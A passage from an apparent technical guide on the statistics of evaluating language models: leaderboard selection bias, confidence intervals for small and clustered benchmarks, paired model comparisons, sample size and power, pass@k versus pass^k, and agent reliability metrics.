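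Leaderboards give companies a strong reason to report results selectively. According to Messing, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch, and that only the highest scorer's result became public. They also found that companies could withdraw unfavourable scores, and that developers of proprietary models had received 61.4% of all match data. Training on Arena data improved performance on similar matches by up to 112%, with no corresponding improvement on other benchmarks.

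Messing estimated how much a company could gain by choosing the best of 27 equally good variants. The gains are in Elo points, the rating scale that Chatbot Arena borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 41 points means winning about 56% of matches:

| How the winner of each match is decided | Gain with about 163 matches per model | Gain with 3,464 matches per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
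| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With more votes, the luck of which people voted averages out, so a company gains much less from choosing. But adding matches doesn't remove the effect of a single judge model's preferences, and most of the possible gain remains after thousands of matches. The figures for 3,464 matches are projections from the smaller sample.

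Real variants differ in quality, so the winner of 27 is probably both better and luckier than the rest. If the variants' true ratings varied as much as their scores varied by chance, the winner's score would exceed its true rating by about 1.4 standard deviations of the chance variation, compared with 2.0 if all the variants were equally good. A company may reasonably test many variants and release the best, but publishing the score used to pick the winner introduces bias. Scoring the winner on a new set of votes would remove that bias.

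The highest-scoring of several prompts or harnesses may suit the particular questions used to choose it, and new runs on the same questions will not remove that advantage. The final score should come from questions the evaluator set aside before tuning.

### Measuring sensitivity in a small pilot

Before the main test, the evaluator can list the choices that a competent colleague might have made differently, such as the prompt, judge, harness, time limit and memory. To test them with the fewest setups, the evaluator can start from the planned setup and change one factor at a time. With two options for each of the five factors, this takes six setups, whereas testing every combination takes 32.

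Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, provides a clear example, because ARC Prize tested it in both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who started with low effort in the standard harness would find that maximum effort adds 45 points and the adapted harness adds 80. Adding both gains to the starting score would give an impossible 143%. Someone who started from the adapted harness would conclude that effort hardly matters. Evaluators should therefore test all combinations of the factors whose effects they expect to depend on each other, and can test the rest separately.

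Some factors are easy to test in combination with others. Fifty questions, two prompts and two runs produce 200 answers, and a second judge can mark those answers without the model generating new ones. A second harness, however, requires new attempts at every task. Messing advises including a broad range of plausible judges, and found in one of his applications that a small pilot gave the same general guidance as a study eight times as large.

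Such a pilot can find only large effects. If a new prompt changes the outcome on 10 of 50 questions, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, the standard error of the change in score is about 6 points. A shift of 3 points would go unnoticed, so a small observed change doesn't prove that the choice is harmless. The factors that seem most likely to affect the score are worth testing again on the whole benchmark.

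When options are interchangeable, the evaluator averages their scores and includes the variation between them in the interval. Otherwise, the evaluator reports a score for each condition. A hypothetical report might read: "62%, averaged over four prompts that ranged from 60% to 63%, with judge A and a one-hour limit. Judge B gave 55%. With a four-hour limit, judge A gave 70%." A reader can see that the prompt hardly matters, that the judges disagree enough to need checking against human markers, and that the model does better with more time.

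## Putting an interval on a score and comparing two models

Even after fixing the prompt, the grader and the other conditions, an evaluator needs an interval to show how far chance could have moved the score. For generalized accuracy, the right way to calculate that interval depends on how many questions there are and whether they are related.

### Many independent questions

Current practice largely follows Miller, who set out the standard formulas for language model tests in 2024. The evaluator first averages the runs for each question, which leaves one score per question. With at least a few hundred unrelated questions, the standard error is:

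√(variance of the question scores / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions. With one run and marks of 0 or 1, the variance is score × (1 − score). A model that solves 64% of 500 questions therefore has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500), or 2.1 points, and a 95% interval of about 60% to 68%.

This shortcut for the variance fails when answers can earn partial credit. If every answer earned half marks, the question scores would not vary, yet the shortcut would give its largest possible value. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 report used the shortcut for all its standard errors, including those for tests with partial credit. Using it on those tests tends to make the intervals too wide.

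### Related questions

DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions on each passage, so its questions are not independent. For such tests, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that treats each group of related questions as a cluster:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*))

SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the overall score, and *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders. If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If not, the products roughly cancel.

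Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model answers all five correctly for ten passages and none for the other ten. The ordinary standard error of its 50% score is 5 points. The clustered standard error also counts the 400 ordered pairs of different questions that share a passage. For each pair, the product of the two questions' deviations from the mean score is 0.25, so the clustered standard error is √(0.0025 + 100/10,000), or 11.2 points. A 50% score on 20 independent questions would have the same standard error.

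Miller compared the two standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error, in points | Clustered standard error, in points | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | About 1,000 |
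| MGSM (250 mathematics problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | About 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, such as 30 questions in six clusters. The only method that worked at every test size was a Bayesian one that estimated how strongly the questions in a cluster were related.

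### Small tests

The ordinary interval assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and that assumption can be badly wrong for a small test. If a model gets 27 of 30 questions right, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 79% to 101%. If it gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each possible true accuracy, it asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this true accuracy would produce. If the true accuracy were 74.4%, the standard error would be 8.0 points and a score of 90% would be just within range. At the upper end, the limit is 96.5%, where the standard error is only 3.3 points. The interval for 27 correct answers out of 30 is therefore about 74% to 97%, and for 30 out of 30 it is about 89% to 100%.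 The formula is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed score and *z* is 1.96.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, 27 correct answers out of 30 give an interval of about 74% to 96%. Bowyer and colleagues checked both methods on thousands of simulated tests with known true accuracies, and they recommend either one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

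Later simulations show how the ordinary interval improves with size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured how often each 95% interval contained the true value. One set of tests was synthetic, and the other consisted of small random samples from real benchmark results:

| Questions | Ordinary, synthetic | Ordinary, real | Wilson, synthetic | Wilson, real |
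|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The ordinary interval did worse on the synthetic tests because many of them had true accuracies close to 0% or 100%. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all of 15 questions right 74% of the time, and the interval then has no width and misses the true value. This problem is smaller for evaluators who expect scores in the middle of the range, but using Wilson has no disadvantage there. For 320 correct answers out of 500, the two intervals differ by only 0.1 percentage points at each end.

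Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the questions thousands of times and takes the range of the resulting scores. It did no better than the ordinary interval on Arawjo's small pass-or-fail tests, because when a model answers all 30 questions correctly, every resample also scores 100% and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval applies only to independent outcomes of 0 or 1. For partial credit, Arawjo recommends computing an interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps its limits between 0% and 100%.

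### What the error bar shows

Charts often show error bars that extend one standard error on either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval. For the model that scored 64%, the bar would run from 62% to 66%, while the 95% interval runs from 60% to 68%.

Arawjo argues in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, that readers see short standard-error bars as a sign of near certainty. He found that AI companies commonly plot these bars, often without labelling them. Scale AI, for instance, printed a number after "±" without defining it. The evaluation organisation METR was the only one he found that plotted and labelled 95% intervals.

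Without a label, "62% ± 3" could mean several things. If the 3 is a standard error, the 95% interval is 56% to 68%. If it is already a 95% margin, the interval is 59% to 65%. If it is the spread between runs, it doesn't measure how much the score would vary on new questions. A label should give the type of interval and its confidence level, the numbers of questions, clusters and runs, and whether the interval accounts for the choice of questions.

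Even labelled error bars are a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models were tested on separate questions and their scores have equal standard errors. If their one-standard-error bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% bars just touch, it would do so about 0.6% of the time. Two 95% bars can therefore overlap even when the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The bars are more misleading still when both models answered the same questions, because they don't reflect how often the models succeed and fail together.

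### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 64% and model B scores 60% on the same 500 questions, with one run each. Their results overlap like this:

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 284 | 36 | 320 |
| A wrong | 16 | 164 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the two scores. Their standard errors are 2.15 and 2.19 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.15² + 2.19²), or 3.1 points. The gap of 4 points is therefore 1.3 standard errors (*z*). If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

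A paired comparison takes the difference on each question, which is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still 4 points. Its variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

(36 + 16)/500 − 0.04² = 0.1024

The standard error is √(0.1024/500), or 1.4 points, so *z* is about 2.8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.5% of the time. The 95% interval for A's lead is 1.2 to 6.8 points, while the unpaired interval is −2 to 10.

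The gain comes from the questions that both models find easy or hard. In general:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Here it is 0.184, so the variance of the per-question difference is 0.230 + 0.240 − 2 × 0.184 = 0.102. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance term. If the models had been tested on different questions, A's lead might have come from getting easier ones, but that can't happen when both get the same questions.

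The 448 questions on which both models had the same result favour neither. If the models were equally good, each of the other 52 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 16 would occur 0.8% of the time. The sign test and McNemar's test are based on this idea.

The two scores alone are not enough for this calculation. If A had solved 120 questions that B missed, and B had solved 100 that A missed, the scores could still be 64% and 60%, but *z* would be only 1.4. Miller therefore asks authors to publish the difference for each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between the models' question scores. The clustered formula also applies to the differences when questions are related.

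Miller's imaginary buyer, who had to choose between Galleon and Dreadnought, can now interpret the six scores better. Galleon's lead in mathematics has an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads on the other two tests, programming and MGSM, but the intervals for both leads include zero, so only Galleon's lead is clear. Dreadnought could still be up to 7 points better at programming, so the buyer shouldn't treat the two as equal there.

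On a small benchmark, the ordinary paired interval can make a lead look more certain than it is. If A alone solves 4 of 50 questions and B alone solves none, that interval is 0.5 to 15.5 points, which excludes zero. Yet if the models were equally good, those four questions would be like coin tosses, and four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before the calculation and gives −1.3 to 16.7 points. For the significance test, *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, uses exact coin-toss probabilities when the models differ on fewer than 25 questions.

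Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for small paired tests, but Arawjo found that Bonett–Price had fewer false alarms and better coverage in the worst cases. Bowyer and colleagues mostly simulated true accuracies from the distribution their method assumes, which favours it. Arawjo tested a wider range of cases, so those results are the better guide for pass-or-fail tests.

### What happens across many pairs of models

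How much pairing helps depends on how similar the two models are. Wang plotted the paired standard error against accuracy for more than 100,000 pairs of models, across many benchmarks and settings. On most benchmarks the points lay close to a single curve, which gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

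The rule follows from the U-shaped distribution of success probabilities in Wang's data, which splits the total variance equally between questions and runs. If two models' success probabilities match on each question, pairing removes the question variance and leaves the run variance of both models. Each model's run variance is half the total variance of one score, so the variance of the paired difference equals that total.

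Readers can use the rule when a paper reports only averages. For A and B it predicts a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with the actual 1.4, so these two models agree more than a typical pair does. A standard error of 2.1 points would give a *z* of 1.9, just short of significance. When the results for each question are available, it is better to calculate the standard error from them.

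Pairing helps less when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests, because their results are then nearly independent. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and he does not correct for clusters.

Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how pairing and repetition work together. For models that score about 50%, the figures are:

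| Method | Standard error of the difference, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Averaging removes the run variance of both models, and pairing removes most of the question variance. Each method leaves the other kind of variance in place, and since the two kinds are about equal here, either method alone gives the same modest improvement. When an evaluator uses both, the remaining variance comes from differences in which questions are hard for each model.

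Pairing can help more when comparing two versions of the same model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same point. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a *z* of 1.7, and averaging each question's score over five consecutive saved versions of the model raised it to 3.5. In this comparison, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from variation between runs.

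### Why repetition helps a comparison more than a score

Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%, but that figure is for single scores. Wang's largest gains are for paired differences, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

The same data can show both effects. Take two models that each have a question variance of 0.20 and a run variance of 0.05, like model S, and suppose that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. With *R* runs of *N* questions, the variance of the paired difference is:

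(question variance of the difference + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / *R*) / *N*

The question variance of the difference is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.04. The run variances do not cancel, because luck in one model's run is independent of luck in the other's, so they add up to 0.10. For 500 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
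|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference, unpaired | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Difference, paired | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Running a model several times on the same questions barely reduces the uncertainty in its score, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Comparing two models question by question cancels much of this uncertainty. Most of what remains comes from variation between runs, which repeated runs reduce. Someone comparing two similar models on an existing benchmark should therefore run both several times. If the models do badly on very different questions, pairing their results cancels little of the uncertainty, and repeated runs again make little difference.

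With enough runs, even a tiny difference between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines one model that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Repeated runs would eventually show that the second is better, but a user who asks either model many times and takes the most common answer would almost always get the right one. Evaluators should decide how large a difference matters before testing for significance.

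### How many questions a comparison needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. In the HumanEval table, the smallest significant difference is 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that size, the measured difference will fall short of it half the time, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors. The difference between A and B has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true difference would have to be about 4 points.

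The number of questions needed for 80% power is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, as a fraction, and *v* is the variance of the difference on one question. For models like A and B, *v* is about 0.10. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,000 questions, and a 1-point gap takes about 8,000.

Miller works through an example in which *v* is 1/9 and detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But that example assumes no run variance. If each model has a run variance of 1/6, as in another of his examples, and runs each question once, *v* rises to 4/9 and the number of questions required rises to about 3,900. He calculates that with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once would reduce the detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8.

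*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the 80% standard to published leaderboards. Comparing five small open models in pairs on four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included every gap of up to 2 points and none above 5. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, also had too few to detect the observed gap with 80% power for four of the nine pairs of neighbours among its top ten models.

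In these counts, an observed gap meets Kotawala's standard only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, so a gap of 2.3 standard errors fails even though it is statistically significant. The standard is most useful before a test, when the evaluator chooses Δ without having seen the results.

Kotawala also found that a paired comparison typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one, which fits Wang's rule of thumb. He describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but Miller derived it for paired comparisons. Evaluators who use some popular general-purpose power calculators can end up with about half the questions they need. Comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the models takes 1,028 questions, but multiplying those calculators' answer for separate groups by 1 minus the correlation gives 515.

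Clustering can greatly increase the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. When Kotawala treated the test's 14 subjects as clusters, the number needed rose to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. That correction is right for a claim about knowledge in general, including subjects the test leaves out, but too severe for a claim about those 14 subjects, since a new version of the test would cover the same ones.

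### Testing many pairs

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that Miller designed his methods for two models, while most reports compare several. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about two pairs on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a difference passes only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.11% of the time. Chance would produce a lead like A's over B 0.5% of the time, so it would pass if the evaluator had planned only that comparison, but not if it was the most striking of 45. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, applies the Bonferroni limit to the clearest difference, divides the 5% by 44 for the next, then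 by 43, and so on until a difference fails. For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which detects more real differences by accounting for the models and questions that the comparisons share.

Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs roughly doubles the number of questions needed to detect a given gap. The correction also raised the number of his comparisons below the 80% standard from 11 to 14. Evaluators can avoid much of both increases by naming the few comparisons that matter before they run the test.

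Picking the top model from many also inflates its score, for the same reason that the best of several runs is too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's questions, re-ranking the models, and measuring how far the new winner's score on the resampled questions exceeds its score on the full set. It uses samples smaller than the original benchmark, because ordinary resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied, and scales the result to the full number of questions.

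They tested the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's questions and scoring the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.4 points too high on average before the correction, and the error after it was 0.7 points. These errors are larger than on full benchmarks, which have twice as many questions.

A version of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from early 2026 had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The scores alone are not enough to show that these seven were real improvements, though a paired comparison might support some of them.

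Xu and colleagues also grouped models whose plausible ranks overlapped. The top group had 13 models with 80% intervals for the ranks and 24 with 95% intervals. These models may well differ in ability, but 500 questions are too few to rank them.

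## Choosing the numbers that summarise one benchmark

A narrow interval shows that an evaluator has measured an average precisely, but the average may still be the wrong number to report. Models S and V both have an expected score of 50%, so measuring the mean more precisely would never help a buyer choose between them. Evaluators can summarise the same results table in several other ways:

| Summary | What it keeps | What it discards | Decision it serves |
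|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Chance of success on one attempt at a question from this mix | Which questions the model fails, and whether it always fails them | Choosing a model that will get one attempt at similar work |
| Scores by topic or difficulty | Where the model does well or badly | Differences between questions in a group, and between runs | Choosing a model for one kind of work |
| Distribution of success rates | How many questions the model solves always, sometimes or never | Which questions those are | Deciding whether retries would help |
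| pass@k | Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts | How many of the attempts succeed | Use where someone can check each answer, and misuse risk |
| pass^k | Chance that all *k* attempts succeed | How close the model came when it missed | Use without supervision |
| One point on a fitted curve | The difficulty at which success falls to a chosen rate | How steeply success falls, and the scatter around the curve | Tracking progress over time |

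### When a summary loses nothing

Suppose a model attempts one question three times and succeeds twice. If the attempts are independent and the success probability stays the same, the failure is equally likely to come first, second or third, whatever that probability is. Once an evaluator knows the number of successes, the order therefore adds no information about the probability and can be discarded. Fisher's term for such a count is a sufficient statistic.

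The same reasoning compresses a whole table. Five runs of 100 questions fill 500 cells, which reduce to 100 counts between 0 and 5. An evaluator who doesn't need to know which question is which can go further and record only how many questions had each count. The expected numbers are:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 40.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 40.6 |
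| Model V | 3.1 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |

A reader can use these six numbers to calculate the mean and estimate question variance, run variance, and pass@k and pass^k for up to five attempts. A paired comparison with another model also requires the count for each question, as does finding weak topics. If the success probability changed between runs, for example because a tool broke during the third, the evaluator also needs the order of the results.

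Sufficiency also depends on the statistical model. Under the ability-minus-difficulty equation that NIST used, the total number of correct answers is sufficient for estimating ability if every AI model attempts the same questions. An AI model that solves the 50 hardest questions and misses the 50 easiest gets the same ability estimate as one that does the reverse. The equation makes the first pattern extremely unlikely, so anyone who saw it would suspect the equation or the answer key, but the pattern can't be seen from the totals alone.

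### The mix of questions behind a mean

A mean depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. In this invented example, two models took different selections from the same pool:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42% |
| Model B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 73% |

A scores 5 points higher than B on both the easy and the hard questions, but B's overall score is 31 points higher because B had mostly easy questions. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Weighting easy and hard questions equally puts A ahead, 60% to 55%.

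This reversal can't happen when both models answer exactly the same questions, but evaluators can lose questions by accident. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes a trial in which three models on free accounts ran out of daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. The missing long tasks inflated the models' success rates by up to 15%.

Even when two models answer the same questions, their ranking can depend on the mix of easy and hard questions if each model does better on one type. Suppose C scores 95% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, while D scores 80% and 40%. C leads by 4.5 points overall if 70% of the questions are easy, but D leads by 9.5 points if 30% are. Readers who have the scores for each type can calculate the result for their own mix of work.

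Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can hide large differences in performance, as the main experiment by Khanal and colleagues shows. They tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 76% and 74% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, but on tasks that take at least two hours, Qwen3 30B scored 34% and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 56%. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of the work completed also fell much more in software engineering (from 0.90 to 0.44) than in document processing (from 0.74 to 0.71).

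Group scores are less precise because each covers fewer questions. If a benchmark has 100 questions in five equal topics, a topic score of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. Even if a model is equally good at all five topics, its best topic score will on average be about 13 points above its true level by chance, so a company that reports only that score will usually overstate the model's ability.

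### At least one success, or all of them

For models S and V, allowing more attempts gives very different results:

| Attempts (*k*) | S, pass@k | S, pass^k | V, pass@k | V, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

S solves its 40 steady questions every time. At *k* = 5, each of its 20 changeable questions has a 31 in 32 chance of at least one success and a 1 in 32 chance of five successes. Its expected scores are therefore 40 + 19.4 = 59.4 for pass@5 and 40 + 0.6 = 40.6 for pass^5. For V, the same two chances apply to all 100 questions.

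A programmer who can test each attempt automatically should look at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A company whose agent will issue refunds unsupervised should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The gap between them can be large for real agents. In a SWE-Bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the mean score was 34.4%, but pass^5 was 15.5% and pass@5 was 52.9%. Pass@k is a poor measure of ability on multiple-choice tests, because someone guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

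To estimate either quantity, the evaluator runs each question *m* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The evaluator then averages the results over all questions. For example, if 3 of 10 runs succeed, both runs fail in 21 of the 45 possible pairs and both succeed in 3, so the estimates are 53% for pass@2 and 7% for pass^2.

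Inserting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the formulas for independent attempts gives biased estimates, here 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced the pass@k estimator, showed that this shortcut is too low on average for pass@k. For the same reason, it is too high on average for pass^k.

The estimators assume that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases for one program as separate attempts. A program that passes 8 of 10 test cases is one failed attempt, and its results don't show how a second program would perform.

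The estimators also need at least *k* runs per question. With only one run per question, an evaluator who wants pass@5 has to assume how the success probability varies across questions. A mean of 50% implies a pass@5 of 97% if every question has the same probability, but 50% if the model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Under the same two assumptions, pass^5 ranges from 3% to 50%.

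A second run narrows the range considerably. If a benchmark is large enough to measure precisely both S's mean and the share of questions it solves in both runs (45%), then pass@5 must be between 56% and 67%, and pass^5 between 33% and 44%.

Khanal and colleagues quote a result from τ-bench, the simulated customer service test that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o completed 61% of its retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was only 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded very reliably on some of them. Khanal and colleagues print the 25% as "pass@8" although they mean pass^8. The two labels are easy to confuse, so evaluators should also define them in words.

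### Evidence that reliability differs from average success

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded prompts.
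- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

Robustness is the accuracy after the change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, as does one that falls from 60% to 48%. Predictability needs more than one metric because confidence can be accurate on average without separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check.

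Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, one more than in the version Princeton used for its response to NIST. They used the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks that remained after removing those with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Among the components of reliability, calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency and the agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve much.

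The paper measures consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. With unlimited runs, S would score 0.80 and V would score 0. With five runs, chance raises their expected scores to 0.84 and 0.20, so comparisons are fair only if the models have the same number of runs.

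This metric also depends on accuracy, because a model that fails every task gets a perfect score of 1. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency may be consistent failure. The results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations.

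Khanal and colleagues ran a larger experiment of 23,392 attempts, in which each of ten models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. They conclude that models rank differently by capability than by reliability. But their "reliability rank" orders models by single-attempt success on the longest tasks, so it reflects a difference between short and long tasks rather than consistency between runs.

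One of the apparent changes in rank is also doubtful. In one of the paper's tables, GLM-4.5 Air ranks first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, and fourth on the longest. In another table for the same harness, it scores 91% on the shortest tasks and ranks fourth on those too. The percentages in the first table all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 99, the number of tasks of each length, so the two tables probably treat the three runs differently. The contrast between Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small appears in both tables.

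Some reliability metrics mostly repeat the averages. Khanal and colleagues divide the variance of outcomes on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio is above 2 for the four strongest models and below 1 for the weakest, and they interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. But the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average, so the averages alone nearly determine the ratio. Qwen3 32B averages 72.7% on shorter tasks and 48.8% on longer ones, which gives a ratio of 1.26, the same as the published figure. DeepSeek V3's averages give 2.2, and the published figure is 2.5.

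### Selective quotation and the lack of a ranking

With twelve metrics, a company has twelve chances to find one on which its model leads. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. A buyer who looks at all the metrics may find that no model is best on every one.

However, ranking models by a single mean suits only one kind of use. V and S have the same mean, but V is far ahead on pass@5 and S is far ahead on pass^5. An evaluator who publishes only the mean chooses one of these rankings for every reader.

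Evaluators can better protect against selective quotation by choosing the headline metric before the test, explaining that choice, and publishing the other metrics in a fixed format whatever they show. Some metrics can serve as minimum requirements instead of part of the ranking. For a refund agent, a company might exclude any model that breaks a rule in more than 1% of cases and rank the rest by pass^5. The buyer then has a ranking, and a seller can't later replace pass^5 with a more flattering metric.

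Rabanser and colleagues also offer a single reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Users may change the weights or drop a metric, such as consistency for a brainstorming tool that should produce varied ideas. This flexibility makes sense for a buyer, but a seller could choose weights that favour its own product, so the weights should be fixed in advance too.

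A different objection is that reliability needs no separate metrics because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy. The possible values of pass^5 show how near:

| Mean score | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

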